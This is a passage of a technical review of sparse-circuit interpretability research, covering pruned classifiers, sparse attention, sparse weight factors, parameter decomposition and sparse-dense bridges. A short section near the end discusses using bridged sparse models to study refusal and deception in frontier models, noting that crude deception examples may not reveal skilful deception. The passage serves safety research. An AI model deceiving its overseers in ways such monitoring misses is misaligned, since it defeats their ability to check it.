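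The sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found is also based on edge counts, so it has the same issue. A dense circuit that connects 50 nodes to 50 others has 2,500 edges. A sparse circuit with a sixteenth as many edges could have more nodes, connecting 78 to 78 others with two edges each. Drori's node counts suggest that this does not fully explain the difference, although he did not use Zhang's controls.

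### Restoring the removed weights

The circuits' size would mean little if they were arbitrary products of the search. To test whether they were, Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% without further training, which reduced average accuracy on the 100 classes to 70%. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights that connect nodes in that class's dense circuit. These were only 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks, but restoring them raised accuracy on the class to 84% on average.

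The next table compares this with other ways of choosing the same number of weights. Damage is the drop in log-probability for the correct class.

| Weights restored | Damage undone after Wanda pruning | Damage undone after magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| In the class's own circuit | 95% | 82% |
| Highest Wanda scores on images of the class | 65% | 55% |
| Largest estimated effect on the class in the dense model | 39% | 66% |

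In a separate check, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and pruning score. Restoring weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage after Wanda pruning and 81% after magnitude pruning, compared with 8% and 6% for weights outside it. Restoring the circuit's weights undid more of the damage for all 100 classes.

This is good evidence that the search finds connections that matter to the class in the full model, which the usual ablation tests cannot establish as directly. The share of other images wrongly assigned to the class rose by only 0.1 points, so the repair did not simply bias the model towards answering "zebra". But after Wanda pruning, the repair also raised accuracy on the other classes by 4.1 points, so the restored weights do not serve only one class. The test also does not show whether a person could explain what the weights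 do, and it used circuits from the dense model, not the pruned ones.

Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy after pruning, with rank correlations of 0.44 for Wanda and 0.54 for magnitude pruning at 90%. For Wanda, however, adding circuit size to known factors, such as the model's confidence, did not clearly improve predictions of this loss.

### Earlier studies of neurons in pruned classifiers

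Earlier work also found that pruning leaves neurons about as interpretable as before. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) examined 2,048 units in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions that activated it overlapped enough with regions people had labelled with one concept, such as a texture or an object. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy.

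After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. The network could therefore learn new features while already sparse, but its neurons still became no easier to interpret. This makes short recovery training a less likely explanation for why Zhang found no consistent improvement in neurons.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network in which Olah and colleagues had found the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. They used an automated score that is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. The score's correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092. But networks with 0.1% accuracy, chance level for 1,000 classes, could score well, so the score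 does not show whether a unit contributes to correct decisions.

### How far this bears on OpenAI's models

Zhang's result does not contradict OpenAI's, because the sparse models differ in several ways:

- **Training.** DeiT-III learned its features with all its weights available, and then had two passes through the data to adapt to a fixed set of zeros. OpenAI's models could change their connections throughout training, so they had far more opportunity to settle on solutions that suit sparse weights.
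- **Sparsity.** After 90% pruning, an MLP neuron in DeiT-III still reads about 77 channels, and accuracy has already fallen to 61.5% in the model finetuned on labels. The average neuron in OpenAI's sparsest models reads about two. A neuron with 77 inputs can still read a concept spread over dozens of channels.
- **Width.** Pruning keeps the network's width, whereas OpenAI made its models wider to compensate for having fewer weights per neuron.
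- **Tasks.** Recognizing a zebra in any photograph may require evidence about shape, texture and background. Choosing between two quotation marks depends on one earlier token, so a very small circuit can be enough.

Any of these differences could help explain why the circuits shrank in one study but not the other. Gao and colleagues varied sparsity and width separately, and fewer nonzero weights and greater width each made circuits smaller, at least by edge count. The effects of the training method and the tasks are harder to separate because the two studies differ in both. Frankle and Bau's results narrow the possibilities slightly because their networks were retrained almost from the start, but those networks were also only mildly sparse, and Frankle and Bau measured neurons, not circuits. A more informative test would be to train a vision transformer with one weight in a thousand nonzero,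 then apply the clamp and compare circuits by both nodes and edges at equal κ.

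## Making trained dense models sparse

Zhang's pruned image classifiers began as dense models, and deleting most of their weights did not shrink their circuits. Several other methods also start from a trained dense model, which saves the compute needed for sparse training from scratch. They remove links between tokens, rewrite weight matrices as products of sparse ones, or leave the model unchanged and search for parts that it uses only occasionally. Researchers then study something derived from the dense model, so their findings may not hold for the dense model itself.

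### Removing attention links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued the training of two language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, with a penalty on attention links. In an ordinary attention head, each token takes at least a little from every earlier token, because softmax never produces a proportion of exactly zero. They added a gate to every link. If token i has the query qᵢ and an earlier token j has the key kⱼ, the gate between them is open with probability

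1/(1 + exp(−qᵢ·kⱼ))

An open gate leaves the link unchanged, and a closed gate sets it to zero. Suppose a head with 64 channels compares one query with two keys, and the products are 4 and −4. Dividing these products by √64 = 8 and applying softmax gives the two tokens 73% and 27% of the attention. Their gates are open 98% and 2% of the time, so the head usually takes 73% of the first token's value and nothing from the second. The proportions left after gating need not add up to 100%, so a head can close all its gates and write nothing.

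Closing a gate removes the link to a token, but the token's key still counts in the softmax, so the key can affect the strength of the remaining links. Without the second token's key, for example, the first token would have got 100% of the attention.

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice, it minimizes

(expected number of open gates) + λ(loss − τ)

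and raises λ while the loss is above the target and lowers it while the loss is below. The pressure to remove links therefore grows for as long as the model can afford it. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of the training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
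| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The loss increases of 0.02 and 0.04 are small, lowering the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% and 4%. A GPT-2 head can form 2,080 links in a text of 64 tokens, and 0.22% of that is between four and five links, so most heads pass nothing to most tokens.

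The sparse GPT-2 still has dense weights. Each head can read all 768 residual channels at any token it attends to, and the MLP blocks are as dense as before. Barez and colleagues therefore list attention-sparse and weight-sparse training as separate methods.

### Smaller circuits, but not the old ones

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching on one head or link at a time, and ranked each by how much patching it changed the model's preference for the correct answer. They then kept only the highest-ranked ones and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of that preference. The tasks included choosing which of two people named in a sentence is the indirect object, completing a year so that it is later than another, and filling in an argument's name in a function's documentation.

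Circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than those in the original models. For one prompt that required copying a letter sequence, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads and the original needed 61.

The reduction in heads is better evidence than the reduction in links. Both versions of a model have the same number of heads, so a circuit with fewer heads leaves fewer parts to explain. Circuits have fewer links partly because the whole model does, about 450 times fewer in GPT-2 and 230 times fewer in OLMo. If the task prompts use a typical share of links, the circuits shrank less than the models did, and each circuit contains a larger share of the remaining links. Zhang found the same pattern for weights in pruned classifiers.

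Fewer links also make attribution graphs easier to interpret, because these graphs do not show which attention heads carry one feature's influence to another. In the sparse GPT-2, accounting for 90% of a typical influence took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs. Analyzing one graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

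Draye and colleagues also measured how closely the sparse GPT-2's circuits match the original's. When they took the same number of top-ranked heads from each model, about 40 to 50% were in both lists. The overlap for individual links within a head was lower, about 5 to 10% on ordinary text, but still above the 2 to 5% they found when they paired heads at random. The figure for heads is harder to judge because its chance level depends on the length of the lists. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random lists would share about 6% of their heads if each had nine, and about 42% if each had 61.

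The researchers do not regard the low overlap as a failure, because they think dense models spread behaviours over needlessly many parts and the extra training reorganizes the computation into simpler pathways instead of just deleting unimportant links. That is plausible, but it conflicts with their description of sparsity as a way of "surfacing the minimal functional backbone underlying model behaviour", since if training built new pathways, the sparse circuit was not already in the dense model. It is also unclear how much of the change the penalty caused, because the main comparisons use the original models and not dense copies with the same extra training. In Zhang's experiments, extra training alone accounted for most of the apparent effect of pruning on neurons.

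Some of the removed links were probably idle. Heads in the later layers of the original GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token, and this attention works like the attention sinks in OpenAI's models. In the same layers of the sparse model, attention to the first token falls to almost zero because closed gates serve the same purpose.

### Rewriting weights as sparse factors

Yan and colleagues make the weights themselves sparse, but in a new form. Sparse weight decomposition replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

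W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one new unit. The unit reads from the input channels where its column is nonzero and writes to the output channels where its row is nonzero. A product of sparse matrices can be dense. For example, a single unit with four read edges and four write edges exactly reproduces a 4-by-4 matrix of 1s, which has 16 nonzero weights.

Most matrices have no exact sparse factors, so the method looks for a good approximation within a budget of K nonzero entries:

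minimize the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

Here h is a vector of activations that the matrix receives on sample text, and ‖A‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in A. The method updates A while B stays fixed, keeping only A's largest entries, and then updates B in the same way while A stays fixed. Boza and Macko had developed this procedure to compress models.

The sample text can be very short. The table shows results for replacing one MLP output matrix in each model. A sparsity of 50% means the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix.

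| Model | Sparsity | Tokens of sample text | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50% | 16,384 | +0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small | 75% | 16,384 | +0.0083 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50% | 2,048 | +0.0007 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 2,048 | −0.0004 |

To reach a similar loss, transcoders needed about 2 million tokens on GPT-2, 25 million on Qwen2.5-3B and 67 to 134 million on Qwen3.5-27B.

The weights can change a lot even when the loss changes this little. At 75% sparsity in GPT-2, the difference between AB and W is 41.5% as large as W (measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries). The loss hardly changes because the method puts most of the error in directions that the activations seldom take. When Yan and colleagues fitted the factors to the weights alone, without sample text, the difference fell to 36.6% but the loss was higher. The approximation is therefore good on typical text,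 but there is less reason to trust it on unusual inputs.

For the circuit comparisons, they matched methods to within 0.001 in loss before removing any units. They ranked the units in the replaced matrix by their estimated effect on a task, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. On GPT-2, sparse factors needed fewer edges than transcoders on all four tasks, both to preserve the behaviour and to damage it when ablated. The same held for Qwen2.5-3B and for Qwen3.5-27B, where some competing methods slightly exceeded the limit on loss difference.

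The advantage of sparse factors over transcoders is smaller in units than in edges. In a version of the GPT-2 test with zero ablation, 75% sparse factors needed 12,303 edges to fully preserve the task about later years, while a transcoder needed 184,320, about 15 times as many. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder circuit had 48 features. The sparse units average 768 edges each, so the sparse circuit had about 16 units, roughly a third as many. This pair was not matched for loss.

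With 768 edges each, these units also have far more connections than the neurons in OpenAI's sparsest models, which have about four. Even if we had the whole circuit, it would have too many edges to inspect one by one.

Yan and colleagues tested whether factorization alone explains the smaller circuits. They rewrote the same GPT-2 matrix as exact products of dense factors, using either singular value decomposition or random directions. Circuits built from these dense factors needed more edges than those built from the sparse factors, but sometimes no more units. Part of the difference in edges is automatic, since every dense unit has 3,840 edges and a unit at 50% sparsity averages 1,536.

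Each of these circuits lies within one matrix while the rest of the model runs normally, so the sufficiency test is fairly easy to pass. Three units in a GPT-2 matrix preserved 96% of the performance on the documentation task, but this may reflect how little the task depends on that matrix more than how the model does the task. Replacing a whole MLP block instead of one matrix gave mixed results, and transcoders did as well on several measures.

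### Replacing every matrix

Errors build up when many matrices are replaced with approximations. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse approximations, keeping 26.8 million nonzero entries, about 32% of the original number, and the loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries on another 16 million tokens without changing which entries were zero, and the loss fell to 3.44.

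A model they trained from scratch with sparse weights reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, after 2.9 billion tokens. Training the sparse factors took less than 1% as much text, not counting the text originally used to train GPT-2. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch did little damage or helped, while the factorized model's circuits passed this ablation test.

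This is a weak comparison with OpenAI's approach, because the model trained from scratch had no sparse activations and its training stopped before it reached its final sparsity. The average neuron still takes input from about 240 channels, since 32% of its weights are nonzero. The experiment shows that sparse factors can reach moderate sparsity with little compute, but not that they can replace training a model with only one in a thousand weights nonzero.

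### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and writes its weights as a sum of components, only a few of which should matter for any one token. The first version estimated each component's importance from attributions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call that version impractical because it takes too much compute and is too sensitive to settings. Their version trains the components so that the output stays the same when random combinations of them are switched off. It recovered known mechanisms better than the first version, but only in toy models.

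Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component reads along one direction v and writes along another direction u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A separate network assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Multiplying the component by any number from g to 1 should leave the output unchanged, so a component can be weakened or removed on tokens where its importance is 0 but must stay at full strength where its importance is 1.

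To catch components whose effects cancel out, the 2026 version adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination.

The decomposition has about 10,000 active components, and the model needs an average of 205 of them to process a token. Each component has dense weights and is sparse only in the sense that the model rarely needs it. Many components in attention layers span several heads, which suggests that a head is often the wrong unit for describing attention.

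| Components in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Random combinations of unimportant components weakened | 2.84 |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The 205 components therefore capture much of the model's behaviour but miss much of what it learned later. Stronger adversaries also break the decomposition. The average KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, even though the adversary could alter only what the importance scores allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness might not be desirable.

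The method has not yet transferred well to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three models. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one text from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. It chose correctly 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. When Yan and colleagues applied the method to one GPT-2 matrix, it did not reach the accuracy they required even after 1.6 billion tokens. Neither group repeated the original setup, which trained the components of all 24 matrices together.

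Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each component to one feature of the model's activations, much as a transcoder does, and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. But it drops the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that any combination of unused ones can be removed. The components are easier to interpret but less closely linked to the original weights.

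*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for sparse computation between features instead of sparse weights. It trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalizes the Jacobian, a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. If both SAEs allow 32 active features, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero for a token, and the penalty pushes most of those towards zero. Each input feature should then affect only a few output features. The MLP itself does not change, but the connections can differ from token to token because the Jacobian describes small changes around one input.

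### Is it still the original model?

| Method | What happens to the original weights | Measured gap from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Further training changes them | GPT-2's loss rises from 3.48 to 3.50, and 5 to 10% of the strongest links match |
| Sparse factors, one matrix | An approximation replaces one matrix | The loss changes by less than 0.01 |
| Sparse factors, whole model | Approximations replace 48 matrices, then training adjusts them | The loss is 3.90 before the extra training and 3.44 after |
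| Parameter decomposition | They stay the same | The loss is 2.94 instead of 2.71 when only the important components are on |

Parameter decomposition has the strongest claim to describe the original model, because its components and remainder add up to the actual weights. But its explanation also includes the claim that most components don't matter on a given token, which is only approximately true. Sparse attention has the weakest claim, since the measurements reported for it suggest that training changed how the model works. This matters less if people use the sparse model in place of the original. The sparse OLMo performs about as well as the dense one on most of the benchmarks that Draye and colleagues tried, so an explanation of it could be useful even if it reveals little about the dense model.

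Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, so a similar loss can't settle the question. A better test is to use an explanation to change the original weights and check whether the predicted effect follows. Yan and colleagues did this for the prompt "The opposite of up is". They used the read direction of one sparse unit to build a small update favouring "down" over "left", and added it to GPT-2's original matrix. The score gap between the two words grew by 0.216, and results on seven unrelated prompts hardly changed. An update based on a randomly chosen unit had more side effects. However, the researchers selected the unit by screening and chose the write direction themselves, so the test supports only the claim about what the unit reads.

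Cao and colleagues came closer to testing a mechanism. In the indirect-object task, one GPT-2 head helps the model avoid the name that appears twice. They identified a pair of components behind this head's attention pattern, and subtracting them from the original weights largely suppressed the pattern. On Qwen3-8B, removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times using Bushnaq and colleagues' method. These results show that a decomposition can find parts with predictable effects in the original model even when the parts do not add up exactly to its weights.

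## What a sparse model can show about a dense one

Decomposing a dense model keeps the explanation close to its actual weights. Another option is to train a separate weight-sparse model, find circuits in it, and argue that the dense model works similarly. Gao and colleagues are interested in this because dense models take far less compute to train and run. They tried linking a sparse model to a dense one directly, and they also suggest that the two kinds of model may learn similar circuits when unlinked.

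### Bridges between two models

A bridge is a pair of learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained beside it. Each attention block and each MLP block has one bridge before it, so a pair of four-layer models has eight. The encoder turns the dense model's residual vector into a vector for the sparse model, using a linear map followed by AbsTopK, which keeps only the values largest in magnitude. The decoder maps the sparse model's vector back to the dense model using only a linear map.

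A bridge has the same form as an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. An ordinary SAE's features only have to reconstruct the activations, whereas a bridge's features also have to be the values that the sparse model computes with. One can therefore look at the sparse weights to see how the sparse model produces and uses a given feature.

Training starts from a finished dense model and adds three losses to the sparse model's usual next-token loss. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse residual vectors before block i, fᵢ the encoder and gᵢ the decoder. The reconstruction loss is

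L_rec = Σ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the squared size of the target. The other two losses come from mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other:

L_dense→sparse = Σ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))

L_sparse→dense = Σ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

Here y is the dense model's normal prediction, and Sᵢ and Dᵢ mean running the sparse and dense models, respectively, from block i onwards. Both losses are low when a mixed run predicts the same next tokens as the dense model.

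The mixed runs matter because a small reconstruction error can badly harm the model's predictions. Suppose a dense vector has a squared length of 100 and stores the type of quotation mark as 1 or −1 along one direction. A translation that loses this direction and keeps everything else has a squared error of 1%, but it removes the information later layers need to close the string with the right mark.

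Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on every mixture of dense and sparse blocks. With eight blocks, there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Their losses cover only the runs that switch models once. Each bridge allows one such run in each direction, so eight bridges give 16 runs. They describe this as a first-order approximation.

If the reconstruction loss reached zero, matching blocks would have to do equivalent work. Writing Mˢ and Mᵈ for the sparse and dense versions of block i, we would have

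Mˢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)) = fᵢ₊₁(Mᵈ(dᵢ))

so translating a vector and running the sparse block would give the same result as running the dense block and translating afterwards. That is a strong constraint, but it applies only to what goes into and comes out of each block. Inside an MLP, the dense model could use fifty neurons for something that the sparse model does with two. The constraint also holds only for the kind of text used in training, and the 2025 paper gives no figures for how close its models came to zero error.

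### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues used bridges to turn a change in one sparse channel into a change in the dense model. They found a small circuit in the sparse model by pruning, then chose by hand a node that seemed important and had a clear meaning. The change to the dense model at token t is

strength × (c′ₜ − cₜ) × r × gⱼ

where cₜ is the channel's value on the actual prompt, c′ₜ is its value on the other prompt of the pair, and gⱼ is the row of the decoder that belongs to the channel. The factor r corrects for the different typical sizes of the two models' residual vectors, because the bridges work on vectors before normalization and the circuit's nodes come after it. A strength of 0 changes nothing and a strength of 1 applies the full difference.

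For example, suppose the sparse channel is 2 at a double quote and −2 at a single quote, and the rescaled decoder row begins (0.1, −0.3, 0.2). The difference is −4, so at full strength the first three dense channels change by −0.4, 1.2 and −0.8. In this way, changing one sparse channel can slightly change every dense channel.

They tried this on two tasks, with one four-layer dense model and a different four-layer sparse model for each task.

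| | Closing a string | Ending a line |
|---|---|---|
| Where the channel is | Input to the last attention block | Input to the last MLP block |
| What the channel shows | The type of quotation mark | Strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except` |
| Prompt | A string opened with a double quote | Code that ends in `return True` |
| Value given to the channel | Its value for a single quote | Its value for `while True` |
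| Effect on the dense model | A single quote becomes much more likely, with a steep rise | A colon becomes more likely than before relative to a newline, with a gentler rise |

Gao and colleagues interpret the first result as an edit to the quote type that the dense model stores at the opening quotation mark. They describe the second as consistent with a partial edit, in which the dense model treats the line a little more like one that should end in a colon.

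These experiments show that the dense model contains directions that carry the two properties and that its later layers use them. They do not show that the dense model computes quote type with two neurons or copies it with a single attention head. Part of the success also follows from the training, because the loss on sparse-to-dense runs trains the decoder to produce vectors from which the dense model can continue correctly. If the sparse model keeps the quote type in one channel, the decoder therefore has to convert that channel into something the dense layers treat as quote type.

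A simpler method that might also work is to subtract the dense model's average activations on double-quoted prompts from those on single-quoted prompts, then add the difference to its activations. A sparse channel would have the advantage of precision, because the average difference includes everything that varies between the two sets of prompts. To show this, researchers would have to compare the side effects of both methods.

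Gao and colleagues call this work a preliminary exploration, which fits its small scope. It covers two easy choices in one small dense model. They selected the channels by hand, and one of the two effects was only partial. In their 2026 ICML abstract, they still call the results on dense models "preliminary".

There is little outside work on this. A user named asher577 released *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is a two-layer sparse model with 1,024 channels, bridged to a dense model with only 128. The sparse model keeps one weight in 64 and was trained on three billion tokens of simple stories. The release includes the weights of the model and its bridges but no steering results. A search in early October 2026 found no published repetition of either steering experiment.

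### The argument from shared circuits

Without a bridge, the case for learning about dense models from sparse ones depends on three premises:

1. Sparse and dense models learn the same circuit motifs, meaning recurring patterns of computation such as finding an earlier token and copying something from it.
2. The motifs persist as models become larger and more capable.
3. People can recognize the motifs in a dense model once they know what to look for.

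Gao and colleagues say only that it seems plausible that transformers learn universal motifs across sparse and dense models and across scales. Barez and colleagues list universality and superposition among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

### Do sparse and dense models learn the same motifs?

The direct evidence from Gao and colleagues is a comparison of sparse and dense models' losses on individual tokens. Largely the same tokens have high loss in both, and the correlation is strong, about as high as between two dense models trained from different random seeds.

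A high correlation is what we should expect even from models that work differently, because most of the variation comes from the text. In Python, the colon after `else` is easy for any competent model, while the name that a programmer gives a new variable is hard for all of them. Suppose that a token's loss is the sum of a difficulty shared by all models, with a standard deviation of 1, and a part specific to each model, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the specific parts of two models are unrelated, the correlation between their losses is still

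1² / (1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92

The comparison with dense seeds shows that making the weights sparse changes the pattern of errors no more than changing the seed does. This doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has established that two dense models trained from different seeds use the same circuits either.

Models can also get the same token right in different ways. OpenAI's sparse models can predict `import` after a module name from their bigram table, without using any neurons, whereas GPT-2 has to store the pair in its ordinary weights. Both could have almost the same loss on an easy token. A more informative comparison would subtract each token's average loss over many models, then check whether a sparse and a dense model do worse than average on the same tokens.

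The long-list attack on the bracket circuit also worked on dense models. This is better evidence of a shared circuit, though not proof, because the attack causes a specific mistake that researchers had predicted.

The circuit that tracks a variable's type works much like the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described in ordinary language models in 2022. It attaches the variable's name to the token that follows it, then finds that token when the name appears again. Induction heads attach each token to the next one, so that when the token reappears, the model can look up what came after it last time. The sparse model seems to have learned a motif already known from dense ones, though Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of their other two.

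Measurements of overlap are less encouraging, since few of the strongest attention links in Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2 matched those of the original. But this measure checks whether the same work happens in the same place, so two models could use an identical motif in different heads and score zero. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to copy a sparse one, and it produced nearly the same output with the work divided differently among its neurons.

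Sparse and dense models can also be expected to differ somewhat, because weight-sparse training favours algorithms that need few connections and dense training does not. A single neuron in a dense model can add up a thousand weak clues, which a sparse neuron with only four inputs cannot do. Some sparse circuits also rely on parts that a dense model may lack. For example, the bracket circuit uses a learned attention sink as its threshold. GPT-2 has no learned sinks, although its later heads often use the first token for the same purpose.

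### Do the motifs persist in larger models?

In their scaling experiments, Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits but did not track whether the same motifs appear in models of different sizes. Their models also cover only a small part of the range of language model sizes. The largest has 14.8 million nonzero weights, while GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, about 12,000 times as many. The frontier models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3 and write whole programs, while the sparse circuits only choose between two possible next tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

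The bracket circuit shows how a motif might disappear in larger models. Its averaging method fails on long lists and after stray brackets. These failures raise the loss, and a larger model has more capacity to correct them. To close brackets reliably in a long file, a model must either use another method or add something to the average. Simple lookups, such as copying a quote type, have no comparable weakness and seem more likely to remain in larger models.

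Researchers could test the premise by training sparse models of several sizes on the same code, finding the bracket circuit in each, and recording the size at which the models stop using the averaging method. If motifs changed often even among small models, researchers would have little reason to expect a catalogue of them to apply to a frontier model.

### Can people recognize a motif in a dense model?

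Almost every connection in a dense model is nonzero, so someone looking for a motif has to decide which connections to include. The obvious method, choosing the largest ones, can fail badly.

In their one-layer transformer, Turner and colleagues measured this for connections between interpretable units. They called a connection *effective* if it changes the model's predictions and *helpful* if removing it raises the loss. Their measure of effectiveness is

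½ × average of Var_p(a)

where a lists how much the connection adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the model's own probabilities p. Suppose one connection adds 0.2 to the score of a token that has a probability of 50%. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01, so the effectiveness is 0.005. Another connection adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.01%. Its effectiveness is about 0.00005. The second connection is five times as large but has a hundredth of the effect, because the token it promotes was never a serious candidate.

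The researchers found helpful and harmful connections at every size. One feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest connections promote Arabic script. Another feature is active on newline tokens, but its connection from the newline token is small and positive, and hard to distinguish from many others. Its largest positive connections come from token positions, but these are misleading because a second path through attention cancels their variation and leaves a roughly constant value. Other features are easier to interpret. For example, the largest connections of a feature for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected.

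Ranking connections by effectiveness works better. The most effective connections are overwhelmingly helpful and about ten times as effective as any harmful one. But even a strict selection left more helpful connections than the transformer has parameters. Someone who knows a motif from a sparse model could search these connections for it, but would also find many other patterns, including some that resemble the motif by chance.

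Gao and colleagues suggest that bridged models could help here. In a bridged pair, researchers can use the sparse model's connections to guess which connections the dense model needs. If the dense model has a strong connection between two translated channels and the sparse model has none, that connection may be interference. It may equally be a real part of how the dense model works that the sparse model doesn't need, so researchers would still have to remove it and measure the loss.

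### A series of interpretable models

OpenAI's researchers make two proposals based on this work. The more ambitious is to train a series of interpretable models with capabilities up to GPT-3's. These would serve as model organisms, like the fruit flies and mice that biologists study for what they have in common with other animals. Researchers would catalogue the motifs in these models and then look for them in frontier models.

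In the short summary of their work, Gao and colleagues call training a fully interpretable, moderate-sized model their main route to impact, ahead of explaining existing dense models. They argue that fully understanding even a system at GPT-3's level could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. On that view, such a model would be worth having even if its circuits did not closely match those of frontier models.

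The most immediate obstacle is the amount of compute that sparse training takes. Understanding the trained models is another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could robustly explain only a small share of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's existing model, so a catalogue based on today's methods would omit most of even that model.

### Sparse models of narrow behaviours

The other proposal is to save computation by studying only one important behaviour, such as refusal, deception or goal-seeking. Researchers would train a sparse model, bridged to a frontier model, only on text that involves that behaviour. Gao and colleagues say this might not be enough to reverse-engineer the frontier model's behaviour fully, but could support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

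The difficulty is choosing the training text. Suppose a frontier model refuses requests when it judges that the person intends harm, and the training set contains only blatant requests for weapons and harmless requests for recipes. A sparse model could match every refusal by detecting words about weapons. Training with bridges makes this shortcut less likely than ordinary training does, because the sparse model must also match the frontier model's activations. But if words about weapons and signs of harmful intent always occur together in the training set, it contains no examples that separate them.

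This matters most for deception, because a safety case has to cover situations that the developers did not foresee. The training set would need examples that the developers knew were deceptive. A sparse model trained on crude lies might show little about how the frontier model behaves when it deceives people more skilfully.

Bridges also take more compute to train as models get deeper. Computing the sparse-to-dense loss at every bridge in a four-layer model requires running 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 dense blocks, the equivalent of 4.5 full passes. In a 96-layer model such as GPT-3, it requires the equivalent of 96.5 full passes for each batch. Sampling a few bridges per batch would avoid most of this compute, but would also train each bridge less. Yan and colleagues object more broadly that training extra sparse models may reduce fidelity to the original.

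### Behaviours without a short description

Both proposals assume that important behaviours have circuits people can understand. In reply to the summary by Gao and colleagues, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. His example was the high-level goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

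Gao and colleagues propose automating the analysis. They suspect that automated interpretability currently lacks good basic units for expressing explanations, and that sparse circuits could provide them. A program might then group thousands of small circuits into larger parts, much as programmers understand software through functions instead of single instructions. Nobody has yet shown that the circuits of a sparse language model can be grouped this way.

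The paper also raises the more pessimistic possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. English past tenses are a small example. The rule "add -ed" is short, but a model that also produces "went", "caught" and "sang" needs a list of exceptions, and no choice of units can make that list much shorter. Sparse training could usefully separate the rule from the exceptions, but if a decision depends on thousands of learned exceptions with no rule behind them, a faithful explanation will be about as long as the list. Gao and colleagues note that this would limit ambitious mechanistic interpretability as a whole, not only their method.

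Researchers disagree about how to respond to this risk. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the goal of understanding networks completely and cites the work on sparse circuits as progress towards it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over a year. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures progress on concrete test tasks. By that standard, a bridged sparse model would have to predict or control a dense model's behaviour better than methods that need fewer resources, and the two steering experiments did not test this.
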